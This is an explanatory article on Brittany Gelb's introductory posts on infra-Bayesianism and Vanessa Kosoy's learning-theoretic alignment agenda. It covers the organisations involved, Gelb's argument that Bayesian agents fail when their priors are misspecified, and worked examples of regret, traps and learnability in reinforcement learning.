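# Brittany Gelb's introductions to infra-Bayesianism and the learning-theoretic agenda

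## Who is Brittany Gelb, and what are these posts for?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn about a world, and act well in it, when none of the agent's hypotheses describes that world exactly. The name comes from Bayesian probability, the standard account of learning from evidence, in which an agent assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses and updates those probabilities as it makes observations. The usual guarantees for that procedure assume that one of the hypotheses is true, and infra-Bayesianism drops this assumption. Each hypothesis is instead a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent chooses the course of action whose worst expected result over the set is best. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published the theory in 2020. It belongs to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme in AI alignment, the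 problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue.

The mathematician Brittany Gelb wrote *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), an introduction to the theory in five posts, with the longer proofs in separate sections. The posts are on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where alignment researchers publish much of their more theoretical work.

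### Gelb, and the organisations behind the posts

Gelb trained as a pure mathematician, first at Muhlenberg College in Pennsylvania and then at Rutgers University, where she began a doctorate in mathematics in August 2021. A fellowship from the US National Science Foundation supported her research from September 2022. Around the start of 2023, she listed her research topics as machine learning and topological data analysis (the study of the shape of data sets), and wrote that she ultimately hoped to do mathematics that would help make AI systems interpretable, safe and aligned with human goals. By then she had spoken at conferences on the geometry of neural networks, on modal logic and on Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. She had also led a group in an alignment reading seminar at Princeton. Her experience mentoring students in measure theory, the branch of mathematics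 infra-Bayesianism relies on most, and her several undergraduate years as a writing tutor are more directly relevant to the posts.

Gelb writes in the acknowledgements of her first post, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned the work and that it then continued in CORAL. She thanks Kosoy for comments and the mathematical examples. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and one of the oldest organisations concerned with alignment. It has also supported Kosoy, who was a research associate there for a time.

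CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is Kosoy's own group. In an undated funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy wrote that its purpose is to create a mathematical theory of agents through the learning-theoretic agenda. The group is small. She put its spending over the previous year at about $400,000, from sources that included MIRI and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and asked for the salary of a third researcher. The application raised nothing. CORAL is legally a project sponsored by another charity, according to its fundraising page, *Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) Project*.

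The third organisation is ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, which works mainly on AI policy and technical standards. Manheim (2022) announced its launch in *ALTER Israel* as an effort to build up academic and policy work in Israel on catastrophic risks. In mid-2025 Kosoy described herself as research lead at CORAL, director of AI research at ALTER and a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa, and said her research was the same at all three. ALTER and CORAL have since become less closely linked. ALTER (2026) calls CORAL's work "substantively separate" from its own, though it still pays Kosoy's salary and gives some administrative help. It expects CORAL's separate funding to last until about the end of 2027.

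It is unclear where Gelb works now. Kosoy's application lists the team as Kosoy and Appel, and ALTER's 2026 update mentions Kosoy's research team without naming its members. The evidence for Gelb's tie to CORAL is therefore her own 2025 acknowledgement, and she seems to be no more closely tied to ALTER than CORAL is.

### What the agenda wants

MATS's *Agent Foundations*, a page on which the research training programme MATS presents Kosoy as a mentor, describes the aim of the learning-theoretic agenda as a mathematical account of general intelligence and value alignment, using tools from computational learning theory and algorithmic information theory. Gelb more concretely describes one broad aim as proving statements about how an AI will behave over time in an environment that it does not know at the start. A typical theorem would set out some assumptions about the world and the learner,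 and conclude that after long enough the learner does nearly as well as if it had known the relevant facts from the beginning. Kosoy hopes eventually to use such results to analyse how an unaligned agent could do harm, and to prove that a given method of alignment works under clearly stated assumptions. These theorems are only as useful as their assumptions are realistic, and infra-Bayesianism is the agenda's attempt to avoid assuming that the agent has the true world among its hypotheses, which is a poor assumption for any agent that acts in the real world.

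### The theory of 2020 and the attempts to explain it

The theory began when Appel, who writes as Diffractor, decided that Kosoy's scattered posts on "incomplete models" deserved one short write-up. An incomplete model is a hypothesis that specifies some features of the world and leaves the others open. For a stream of binary digits, "every other digit is 0" is an incomplete model because it fixes half the digits and gives no probabilities for the rest. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel and Kosoy recount that the existing mathematics did not really work once they went into the details. Kosoy then found a more general structure that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and the short post became five months of work. They credit Kosoy with almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel with the writing and with turning sketches into proofs.

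Statisticians and economists had long studied sets of probability distributions under the name of imprecise probability, and in 1993 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published essentially the same rule as Kosoy and Appel's for revising such beliefs on new evidence. Kosoy and Appel mainly added the connection with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and seeing what follows, and with decision problems in which someone predicts what the agent will do.

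Their posts were hard to read. The authors warned that nobody could read them in a single sitting, since each new concept built on the one before, and they organised a group reading on a chat server for people who wanted help. In a later review of the introduction, one of them wrote that he could by then explain much of the material better from scratch and was writing a "living textbook" to do so. Meanwhile, others tried to make the theory easier to understand. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI alignment research, interviewed Kosoy for an episode. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, the site's index of posts on the subject, also lists a long walkthrough by the blogger adamShimi from January 2021, a "distillation" by Thomas Larsen from May 2022, a set of exercises and a series of videos for beginners from that September, and a non-technical explanation by David Matolcsi from April 2023. On 23 March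 2022, Kosoy and a colleague advertised a paid job for someone to help communicate the theory, and the advertisement has received more votes from readers than the introduction has. In March 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered 500 dollars to anyone who could explain the theory in the language of game theory.

Some of the later efforts started with ordinary learning theory, which the 2020 posts assume readers know. Kosoy put a course of video lectures on the agenda online in October 2024. In January 2025, Gergely and Kōshin offered a six-week course in *Announcement Learning Theory Online Course*, at four hours a week, for people with the mathematical background of an undergraduate math major. They planned the
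subject to run from classical learning theory to infra-Bayesianism, but the course would cover only the first part.

Gelb's posts give a full introduction and have become the recommended starting point. A note at the head of the 2020 introduction now advises newcomers to read Gelb instead, because the older introduction "uses obsolete notation and is not optimized for pedagogy", though it adds that the old sequence still has some results that appear nowhere else. The main posts are about equally long. By the reading times LessWrong displays, the three from August 2020 take 82 minutes in total and Gelb's five take 79, but the proofs take 153 minutes in the 2020 posts and 24 in Gelb's. Diffractor and Vanessa argue in their introduction that sets of probability distributions are too limited for their purposes, and move at once to a more general and less familiar object. Gelb spends one post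 on the classical theory and two on plain sets of distributions, and introduces a more general object only in the last. The 2020 posts also have the agent maximise its worst-case utility, while Gelb has it minimise its worst-case loss, which is the same idea with the sign reversed.

### The five posts

All five appeared in 2025.

1. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (1 May) gives the motivation, with a thought experiment in which a Bayesian accepts bets that lose money on average.
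2. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (17 May) sets out the classical theory: environments, policies, expected loss, and what it means for an agent to learn.
3. *An Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* (22 August) replaces single distributions with closed, convex sets of them, called credal sets, and rebuilds the definitions of the second post on that basis.
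4. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* (17 September) treats planning in a world that moves from state to state with probabilities known only to lie within certain sets.
5. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* (3 December) generalises credal sets once more and applies the result to puzzles in which a predictor knows how the agent will choose.

Each post after the first has a separate section of proofs, which Gelb published on the same day as the post or the day before. As of late May 2026, LessWrong listed nothing further by her on the subject. Researchers have begun to cite the posts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which describes an implemented infra-Bayesian agent, cites Gelb alongside Kosoy on the motivation for such a theory.

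### The basic terms

The posts use a few terms from reinforcement learning, which an everyday example can illustrate. A commuter goes to work each morning by bus or by bicycle. She is the *agent*, her *action* is taking the bus or the bicycle, and her *observation* is what she sees afterwards. When she takes the bus, she sees whether it was punctual or late, but when she cycles, the journey is always the same and she learns nothing about the bus.

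The *environment* is the other side of this exchange. The theory defines it narrowly as a rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given everything that has happened so far and the action just taken. Two examples are "the bus is late one day in ten, regardless of the past" and "the bus is late whenever it was late the last time she took it, and otherwise one day in twenty". The rule doesn't have to be simple.

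*Loss* is a number between 0 and 1 that the agent tries to keep low. Say the commuter's loss is 1 for a late bus, 0 for a punctual bus, and 0.35 for the bicycle, which is reliable but tiring. Most textbooks have the agent maximise rewards instead, which makes no substantive difference.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing the agent's next action based on what has happened so far. It has to cover every way events might go, not just the choice for one morning. "Always cycle" is a policy, and so is "take the bus until it is late once, then cycle forever".

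The commuter does not know which environment she is in. Each environment she considers possible is a *hypothesis*. Suppose she has two hypotheses, a good bus line that is late with probability 0.1 each day and a bad one that is late with probability 0.5. Her *prior* is the probability she gives each hypothesis before observing anything, say one half each. With that prior, the bus has an expected loss of ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.30, which is lower than the bicycle's 0.35, so she takes the bus on the first morning.

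The bus is late. A late bus is five times as likely on a bad line as on a good one, so by Bayes's rule the probability of a good line falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The expected loss of taking the bus rises to 1/6 × 0.1 + 5/6 × 0.5, or about 0.43, so the next morning she cycles. Cycling gives her no information about the bus, so if she only ever looks one day ahead, her probabilities never change and she cycles for the rest of her working life. If the line was good all along, she loses 0.35 a day instead of an average of 0.10, even though each decision was the best one given what she believed that day. A commuter who planned further ahead would have taken the bus a few more times to find out. The theory therefore compares whole policies by their losses over many days, with later days counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

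So far, the commuter's only problem is that she stopped looking. One of her two hypotheses was true, and with more bus rides she would have found out which. She would be worse off if the delays came from roadworks that follow a timetable neither hypothesis accounts for. Bayes's rule would still give her probabilities for the good line and the bad line that always add up to 1, and she would see no sign in them that both hypotheses were false.

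## Why does Gelb say Bayesian agents are inadequate?

The commuter whose bus runs late because of roadworks has a misspecified prior because she gives probability zero to the environment she is actually in. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb argues that every Bayesian agent in the real world has the same problem. A prior has to leave out some environments, and the theorems that justify Bayesian learning hold only if it includes the true one. The real world is too complex for any agent to represent as a hypothesis.

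An agent that considered every possibility and favoured none would learn nothing from the past. Suppose it treats all sequences of a hundred binary digits as equally likely. After ninety-nine zeros, it still gives the last digit an even chance of being 0, because one of the two remaining sequences ends in 0 and the other in 1. To learn, an agent must favour some patterns in advance. Gelb cites the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory, which establish this more generally. For any learner with limited data, there is a world in which it does badly and some other learner does well.

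If the prior gives the true environment a probability above zero, the prior has a *grain of truth* and the setting is *realizable*. The grain can be very small, such as 1/1000. The agent's probability for any course of events is a weighted average over its hypotheses, so Q(h) ≥ P(h)/1000 for every history h, however long, where Q is the agent's probability and P is the true one. If the agent's forecasts stayed worse than the true ones by a fixed margin, Q(h) would shrink relative to P(h) without limit, which the inequality rules out. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a strong result of this kind, the merging of opinions theorem, which shows that the agent's forecasts of the whole future come to agree with the true probabilities. If the prior gives the truth a probability of 0, the inequality becomes Q(h) ≥ 0, which is always true, so the argument no longer works.

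Even in the realizable case, the theorem covers only the policy the agent follows. Gelb adds in a footnote that the agent may stay wrong about what it would have seen under another policy, as the commuter stayed wrong about the bus after she stopped taking it.

### Three sequences of coin flips

Gelb's first example is an agent that watches coin flips. It assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has a fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely beforehand. Bayes's rule then reduces to Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability of heads on the next flip, after h heads in N flips, is (h+1)/(N+2). This is 1/2 before any flips and 2/3 after one flip that lands heads.

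If the coin really has a fixed bias, the rule's forecast converges to it. (Strictly, a prior spread evenly over all biases gives each exact bias probability zero, so there is no grain of truth here in the sense above. The convergence comes from the law of large numbers.)

Suppose the flips alternate, with tails on odd rounds and heads on even ones. The forecast settles at 1/2, and Gelb counts this as a misspecified prior that still yields a reasonable approximation, since no fixed bias describes the sequence better. The approximation is excellent for guessing how many heads will come up in the next thousand flips. But it is slightly worse than useless for betting on the next flip, because after 1, 3 and 5 flips the forecast probability of heads is 1/3, 2/5 and 3/7, and each time the next flip is heads.

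In the last sequence the outcomes come in blocks that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on.

| Block just finished | Flips so far | Heads so far | Probability of heads next | Block to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 6/17 ≈ 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 22/33 ≈ 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 22/65 ≈ 0.34 | 64 heads |

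The agent's forecast never settles. At the end of each block, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that is about to stop appearing, and it takes longer to correct itself each time. It favours the wrong side for 3 flips of the block of 8, 5 of the block of 16, 11 of the block of 32 and 21 of the block of 64. Someone who always bet on the side the agent favoured would still win about two flips in three, but someone who guessed "the same as last time" would be wrong only once a block. The agent cannot find that rule, however many flips it sees, because all its hypotheses treat the flips as independent.

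### What Bayesian statisticians say

Statisticians have long worked with models they know to be false. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, writes that practical analyses almost never satisfy the assumptions behind Bayes's rule. Statisticians' vocabulary differs from Gelb's, which can cause confusion. To a statistician, a misspecified prior often means that the right hypothesis is in the model but has a badly chosen weight, which more data will usually correct. Gelb means something closer to what Jewson calls a misspecified model, in which no hypothesis matches the process behind the data, a problem that more data generally doesn't fix.

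In many such cases, the agent's probabilities still concentrate on the hypothesis closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If g is the true distribution and p is the distribution under a hypothesis, this divergence is the average of log g(y) − log p(y) over data y drawn from g. Robert Berk published the classic result in 1966. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives a simple version, which assumes independent observations from a single fixed distribution and a finite list of hypotheses, each with nonzero prior probability and one strictly closer to the truth than the rest.

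The closest hypothesis can be a bad one to act on. Suppose the commuter's bus is late three days in ten, which fits neither of her hypotheses. A neighbour who takes it every day tells her whether it was late. After 100 days with 30 late buses, she favours the bad line (late one day in two) over the good one (late one day in ten) by more than a thousand to one. She therefore expects a loss of about 0.5 from taking the bus, so she cycles instead, at a loss of 0.35. The bus's true expected loss is 0.30, but more reports will make her surer that it is the bad line. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that the closest parameter "may not always be meaningful or desirable", particularly when the data contain outliers. The divergence is very sensitive to outliers because log p(y) falls without limit as p(y) approaches zero.

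In worse cases, a hypothesis rules out something that in fact happens, which puts it infinitely far from the truth by this measure. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) points out that the usual consistency results all fail if the prior contains only hypotheses at infinite distance.

Results like Berk's also need a fairly stable source of data. Kosoy said on AXRP that one can sometimes prove guarantees for a misspecified Bayesian if the environment is ergodic, meaning roughly that it settles into a stationary distribution. She thought this assumption was far too strong, since physical systems settle in that way when they reach thermodynamic equilibrium, and everything interesting in the real world happens before then.

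The frequency of heads in Gelb's doubling blocks never settles either, so no single bias is closest in the long run. The agent still becomes more confident. After 511 flips it is 95 per cent sure that the bias lies between about 0.63 and 0.71, and after 1,023 flips it is equally sure that the bias lies between about 0.30 and 0.36. Jewson explains that even with a stable source, a 95 per cent interval from a misspecified model need not contain the target in about 95 per cent of repeated samples.

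Jewson reviews several remedies. The simplest raises the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each observation counts for less. With a power of one half, the commuter's odds after 100 days would be only about 35 to one, but they would still be growing in the wrong direction. A more thorough remedy replaces the likelihood with a loss function that suits the purpose, which can change which hypothesis is favored. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) builds caution into the decision rule through a parameter for the decision-maker's fear that the whole model is wrong. This remedy is the closest in spirit to infra-Bayesianism. So statisticians agree with Gelb that misspecification is normal and that Bayes's rule does not correct it, but they have mostly responded by modifying the Bayesian method.

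### Why the truth is always missing

Gelb argues that an agent in the real world can never have a fully correct model of the world, because it cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. She calls this problem *irreflexivity*. The agent has to work out what many hypotheses predict and then choose an action, so running the agent takes more computation than running any one of the hypotheses.

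On AXRP, Kosoy gave a second reason why an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. If someone told you what you were going to do, you might listen and do the opposite. A program can store a complete copy of its own code, but it can't run that copy to find out what it will decide, because the copy would have to run a copy of its own, and so on without end.

In the same interview Kosoy concluded that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity." All their hypotheses take little computation, so they are certain that the world does too, and no evidence can change their minds. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether a Bayesian could simply spread probability over a set of distributions. Kosoy answered that the average of many distributions is itself a single distribution. An agent that knows only that every other digit is 0 would still assign definite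 probabilities to the remaining digits, which might follow a rule that no computer could work out.

Gelb lists four settings relevant to alignment where the truth lies outside the agent's hypotheses. One is the real world, because of its complexity. Another is any environment that contains the agent. Classical reinforcement learning assumes *Cartesian duality*, meaning that the agent and environment are separate and exchange only actions and observations. But a real AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world, where people or the system itself can change its code. An environment that contains the agent is at least as complex as the agent, so irreflexivity applies.

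Self-modification raises the same difficulty, because an agent that rewrites itself needs a model of itself to foresee the result. Gelb connects this to the problem of keeping an agent aligned as it changes. The agent might build a more intelligent successor or several sub-agents, or its training might produce an inner optimiser with an unintended objective. Her last setting is a world of agents that model one another. If one agent, Omega, has a perfect model of another, Bob, then Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would have to contain a perfect model of Bob. Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people according to what it expects them to choose, is an example of this setting.

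A reader objected in the comments that a learner may not need to simulate a hypothesis to learn that it is true. Suppose a function gives each graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines) a number, and there are only two hypotheses about what the number is. One is that it is the size of the largest clique, a group of points that are all joined to one another. The other is that it is the size of the largest independent set, a group in which no two points are joined. Both sizes are NP-hard to compute, so no known method is fast on all large graphs. Yet a learner that can choose which graph to ask about needs only one question. It can ask about a triangle, where the largest clique has three points and the largest independent set has one. The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the class of hypotheses as a whole, and not on how hard each one is to compute.

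Kosoy replied that this is true but "mostly immaterial". Outside contrived examples, she wrote, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. She thought it extremely implausible that anyone could find a class that people can specify without already knowing everything about the universe, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. We build learning algorithms because we don't know most of what we want them to learn, so the class has to be broad and mostly uninformative.

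A theorem in *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) gives "contrived" an exact meaning for a related question. Some classes are learnable in principle, but no computer program can learn them. The known examples depend on an arbitrary numbering of proofs, formulas or programs, and the theorem shows that, under mild assumptions, every such example must be unnatural in this way. It does not settle the dispute over cliques, because both of those functions are computable and neither is artificial.

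The objection does show that an agent can identify a hypothesis it lacks the compute to run. But an agent that chooses actions by their expected loss also needs predictions, and a learner that knows the function measures cliques still cannot predict what number a large new graph will get. Kosoy's stronger point is that two hypotheses are easy to tell apart when someone has supplied both and promised that one is true, but nobody can make that promise about the real world.

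### Betting against Omega

In Gelb's second example, Bob plays a betting game with Omega. The game has two yes-no questions, A and B, and all four combinations of true answers are equally likely. Omega asks Bob one of the questions, and Bob can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and an incorrect one loses $1. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and what Bob would say.

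Bob is a Bayesian, so he has a single probability distribution over the true answers and Omega's choice of question. He assumes that his answer influences neither. Whatever his distribution is, it gives one of the two answers to the question he hears at least a ½ probability of being right. He therefore expects to gain at least ½ × 1.1 − ½ × 1 = 0.05 dollars from the bet, so he takes it.

But Omega knows how Bob would answer each question. Bob is right about both with probability 1/4. Otherwise he is wrong about at least one, and Omega asks him one that he gets wrong. His true expected gain is therefore ¼ × 1.1 − ¾ × 1 = −0.475 dollars a round.

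Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that look fair in advance and together guarantee a loss. The term fits loosely, because Bob loses on average but still wins one round in four. Also, the bookmaker in the classic Dutch-book argument knows nothing that the customer doesn't, while Omega knows the answers and knows Bob. Bob could protect himself with the hypothesis that he is usually wrong about whatever Omega asks him. Gelb recognises this, but she points out that Bob would have to give up his causal assumption and accept an odd causal structure for the world. Still, the hypothesis is easy to state, and if Bob had it in his prior, he could learn from his losses to decline the bets. The example therefore shows only that a Bayesian can lose heavily when the prior leaves out the right hypothesis about Omega.

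Ingrid, Gelb's infra-Bayesian, instead looks at the worst case over a credal set, which here contains every distribution Bob might have held. If she would say yes to both questions, then under one distribution in the set, Omega asks B when only A's correct answer is yes, and asks A in the other three cases. She is then right only when both correct answers are yes, and expects −0.475. A similar distribution exists for every other pair of answers. Answering one question and refusing the other is slightly worse.

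| Ingrid's plan | Worst case in the set | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on both questions | Omega asks one she gets wrong whenever there is one | −0.475 |
| Bet on A, refuse B | Omega asks A only when her answer to A is wrong | −0.50 |
| Refuse both | Omega's choice makes no difference | 0 |

She declines, without having to model how Omega thinks.

The table leaves out a better plan. Ingrid could toss a coin in private after hearing the question and let it decide whether she bets on yes or no. If Omega cannot foresee the toss, she is right half the time whichever question it picks, so she expects to gain 0.05 even in the worst case. Refusing is the best she can do only if Omega also foresees the coin often enough, or if the rules forbid random choices, as Gelb's later definitions do by having agents choose among deterministic policies. If Omega foresees the coin in a fraction q of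 the rounds and picks a question blindly in the rest, Ingrid expects 0.05 − 0.525q, which is negative once q is above about one in ten.

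## What does it mean, in the classical theory, for an agent to learn?

Bob can lose to Omega round after round without improving, because his prior has no hypothesis from which he could learn to decline. We need a definition of learning to say exactly what he fails to do. Gelb uses the one from classical reinforcement learning, which she explains in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*. In the classical theory, each hypothesis is still a single environment.

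Gelb's running example is a bird with three levers. When the bird steps on a lever, either seeds fall out of a feeder or nothing happens. Lever 1 gives seeds with probability 0.9, Lever 2 with probability 0.5 and Lever 3 with probability 0.3. These probabilities never change, but the bird doesn't know them. This kind of problem is called a stochastic bandit.

### Histories, environments and policies

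At each step, the agent picks an action from a finite set A and then receives an observation from a finite set O. The bird has three actions and two observations, "seeds" and "no seeds". A *history* is a finite sequence of action-observation pairs, possibly empty, and a *destiny* is an infinite one. Gelb assumes the steps go on forever, which she considers more realistic for an agent in the open world than a process that restarts after a fixed number of steps, as in repeated games of Go. The set of histories is countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the set of destinies is uncountable if the agent has at least two actions.

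An *environment* is a function μ that takes a history h and an action a and returns a probability distribution over observations. The probability of observation o is μ(o | h, a). For the bird, μ(seeds | h, Lever 1) = 0.9 whatever h is. In other environments, the probabilities depend on the history. Gelb mentions a lever that always gives seeds unless it was the last one visited, in which case it gives them half the time.

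A *policy* is a function π from histories to probability distributions over actions. It is deterministic if it always gives one action probability 1, and stochastic otherwise. For example, one of Gelb's birds follows a stochastic policy. On the first step, it tosses a coin to choose between Levers 1 and 2. After that, two thirds of the time it takes the lever with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random.

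A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history. The probability of a₀o₀a₁o₁ is

π(a₀) × μ(o₀ | a₀) × π(a₁ | a₀o₀) × μ(o₁ | a₀o₀a₁),

and longer histories add further factors in the same way. The coin-tossing bird steps on Lever 1 and gets nothing with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A standard theorem of measure theory extends these probabilities uniquely from histories to destinies. (One reader noticed that the post's general formula for this distribution did not sum to 1, and received a correction.)

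### Total loss

The momentary loss is a number between 0 and 1 for each history. The bird's is 0 if the history ends with seeds and 1 if it doesn't. If Lₜ is the momentary loss at step t, the *total loss* of a destiny is

(1−γ) × (L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + γ³L₃ + …),

where the time discount γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so the factor (1−γ) turns the sum into a weighted average, which also lies between 0 and 1. The post's formula let each step's loss depend only on the latest observation, although Gelb had defined momentary loss as a function of the whole history. A reader pointed out the mismatch, and the reply agreed that the formula should have covered the general case.

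The discount determines how far-sighted the agent is. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the weight, but at γ = 0.999 they carry only 1 per cent. Gelb's example of a short-sighted agent is a famished bird, which may miss the best lever for the same reason the commuter gave up on the bus.

Averaging the total loss over destinies gives the expected total loss of policy π in environment μ. A bird that always uses Lever 1 has an expected total loss of 0.1 at every γ, and one that always uses Lever 3 has 0.7.

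### Why a best policy exists

An *optimal policy* for an environment is one with the smallest expected total loss there. In some theories of this kind, an environment can have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent loses 1 a day until it claims a prize, and 1/n a day afterwards if it claims after n days. If it cares only about its long-run average loss, waiting one more day is always better, but never claiming gives an average loss of 1, so no policy is best. Discounting solves the problem. The total loss becomes (1−γⁿ) + γⁿ/n, and at γ = 0.9 the best plan is to wait four days, for a loss of about 0.51.

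Gelb's Proposition 1 is that when A and O are finite, every environment has an optimal policy, and at least one optimal policy is deterministic. The proof uses the fact that a continuous function on a compact space attains its minimum. Compactness here means that every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy.

For a single history, the possible distributions over two actions form a line segment, and those over three actions form a triangle. Both are closed and bounded, and therefore compact. A policy assigns one such distribution to each history, so the space of all policies is also compact by Tychonoff's theorem.

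Gelb measures the distance between two distributions by the total-variation metric, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. This metric comes from half the 1-norm, which adds absolute values, but Gelb wrote that it comes from the Euclidean norm. A reader who pointed this out got the reply "Good catch, this sentence is very confused." The error doesn't affect the proof, because the same sequences converge under both norms.

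To prove continuity, suppose a sequence of policies converges to π, which means that at each history, their action probabilities approach those of π. Only finitely many histories have N steps or fewer, so from some point on the policies almost agree with π on all of them, and their expected losses over those steps are close to π's. The steps from N onwards have a combined weight of only γᴺ, which is less than 0.00005 when γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000. The proof cuts off these late steps for both π and a policy in the sequence, compares what is left, and makes each of the three resulting errors smaller than a third of the desired tolerance. The long-run average loss gives all its weight to the distant future, so it can jump in the limit. In the prize example, "wait n days, then claim" converges to "wait forever", but the average loss jumps from nearly 0 to 1.

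In her *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, Gelb handles the late steps with the dominated convergence theorem and an extra lemma. The bound γᴺ would be enough on its own because it is the same for every policy.

An agent cannot do better by randomising, because a stochastic policy is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic ones. One commenter gave the example of an agent that goes left or right with equal probability on each of two turns, which is the same as picking one of four fixed plans with probability ¼ each. The average loss of the four plans can't be lower than the loss of the best one. The proof section writes this average as a sum over a countable set, but with two or more actions there are uncountably many deterministic policies, so the sum should be an integral. The conclusion still holds with this correction.

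### Regret and traps

The *regret* of a policy π in an environment μ is the expected total loss of π minus that of the optimal policy for μ. This compares π with the policy of an agent that knew μ from the start. A bird that always uses Lever 3 has a regret of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

An agent that doesn't know μ has a prior ζ over several environments. The prior defines another environment, the *Bayes mixture*, which at each history averages the predictions of these environments, weighted by their updated probabilities. A *Bayes-optimal* policy is an optimal policy for this mixture, so Proposition 1 guarantees that one exists. The *Bayesian regret* of a policy, written BReg(π, ζ, γ), is its average regret across the environments, weighted by the prior. A Bayes-optimal policy minimizes Bayesian regret, because the lowest achievable expected loss in each environment doesn't depend on the learner's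 policy.

The smallest possible Bayesian regret can still be large. Gelb illustrates this with HeavenHell, an example from Marcus Hutter, who developed a mathematical theory of universal AI. If the agent's first action is left, it goes to heaven and has a loss of 0 forever. If its first action is right, it goes to hell and has a loss of 1 forever. Gelb adds an opposite environment, in which left leads to hell and right to heaven, and a prior that gives HeavenHell a probability of 0.4 and its opposite 0.6.

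| First move | Regret in HeavenHell | Regret in the opposite | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The best first move is right, which gives a Bayesian regret of 0.4. The regret is the same at every γ because the total loss is always 0 or 1, so a more patient agent does no better. The agent finds out which environment it is in after one step. If it went left and sees heaven, Bayes's rule raises the probability of HeavenHell from 0.4 to 1. But if it went the wrong way, it can do nothing with this knowledge.

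Gelb calls a state like hell a *trap*, meaning that it keeps the agent's regret above some fixed positive amount however close γ is to 1. The result depends on how one scores the agent. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter also considers counting an agent's wrong decisions instead of the reward it loses. By that count, going to hell is one mistake, and an agent is asymptotically optimal if the probability of a wrong decision tends to zero. Regret includes all the reward lost because of that mistake, so it is the more useful measure if some mistakes are irreversible.

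### What counts as learning

A class of environments is *non-anytime learnable* if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret tends to 0 in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. The policies don't have to be optimal at any particular γ.

HeavenHell and its opposite are not learnable as a pair. If a policy goes right first with probability p, its regret is p in HeavenHell and 1 − p in the opposite. The two regrets add up to 1, so they can't both tend to 0. Each environment is learnable on its own, since the agent can follow the optimal policy for it.

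For an example of a learnable class, suppose the bird knows that its levers give seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, but not which lever is which. It has six hypotheses, one for each possible order. It could cycle through the levers until it has tried each one 50 times, and then stay with the one that gave seeds most often. The probability that it picks a wrong lever is below one in fifty thousand. While exploring, it loses an average of about a third of a unit per step compared with a bird that knows which lever is best. The regret from these 150 steps is about 0.26 at γ = 0.99, 0.05 at γ = 0.999 and 0.005 at γ = 0.9999. For the total regret to approach 0 as γ approaches 1, the bird's choice must also become more reliable. It can try each lever about 1/√(1−γ) times, so that the number of tries grows without limit while exploration's share of the total weight shrinks to 0.

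"Non-anytime" means that the bird may use a different policy for each γ. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves an earlier theorem in which the agent similarly has a different policy for each length of life. Hutter calls this the theorem's "unattractive point". He then gets a single policy for all times by using discounts such as 1/k² at step k, which make the agent look further ahead as it gets older. A fixed geometric discount like Gelb's doesn't work here, because the agent always looks about the same distance ahead, and at some point further exploration may stop being worthwhile.

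### When a Bayes-optimal agent learns

The bird's exploration schedule was designed by hand. Gelb's Proposition 2 gives conditions under which a Bayesian agent learns without a hand-designed schedule. A prior is *non-dogmatic* if it gives every environment in the class a probability above zero. If a countable class is learnable, then for any non-dogmatic prior on it, the Bayes-optimal policies learn the class.

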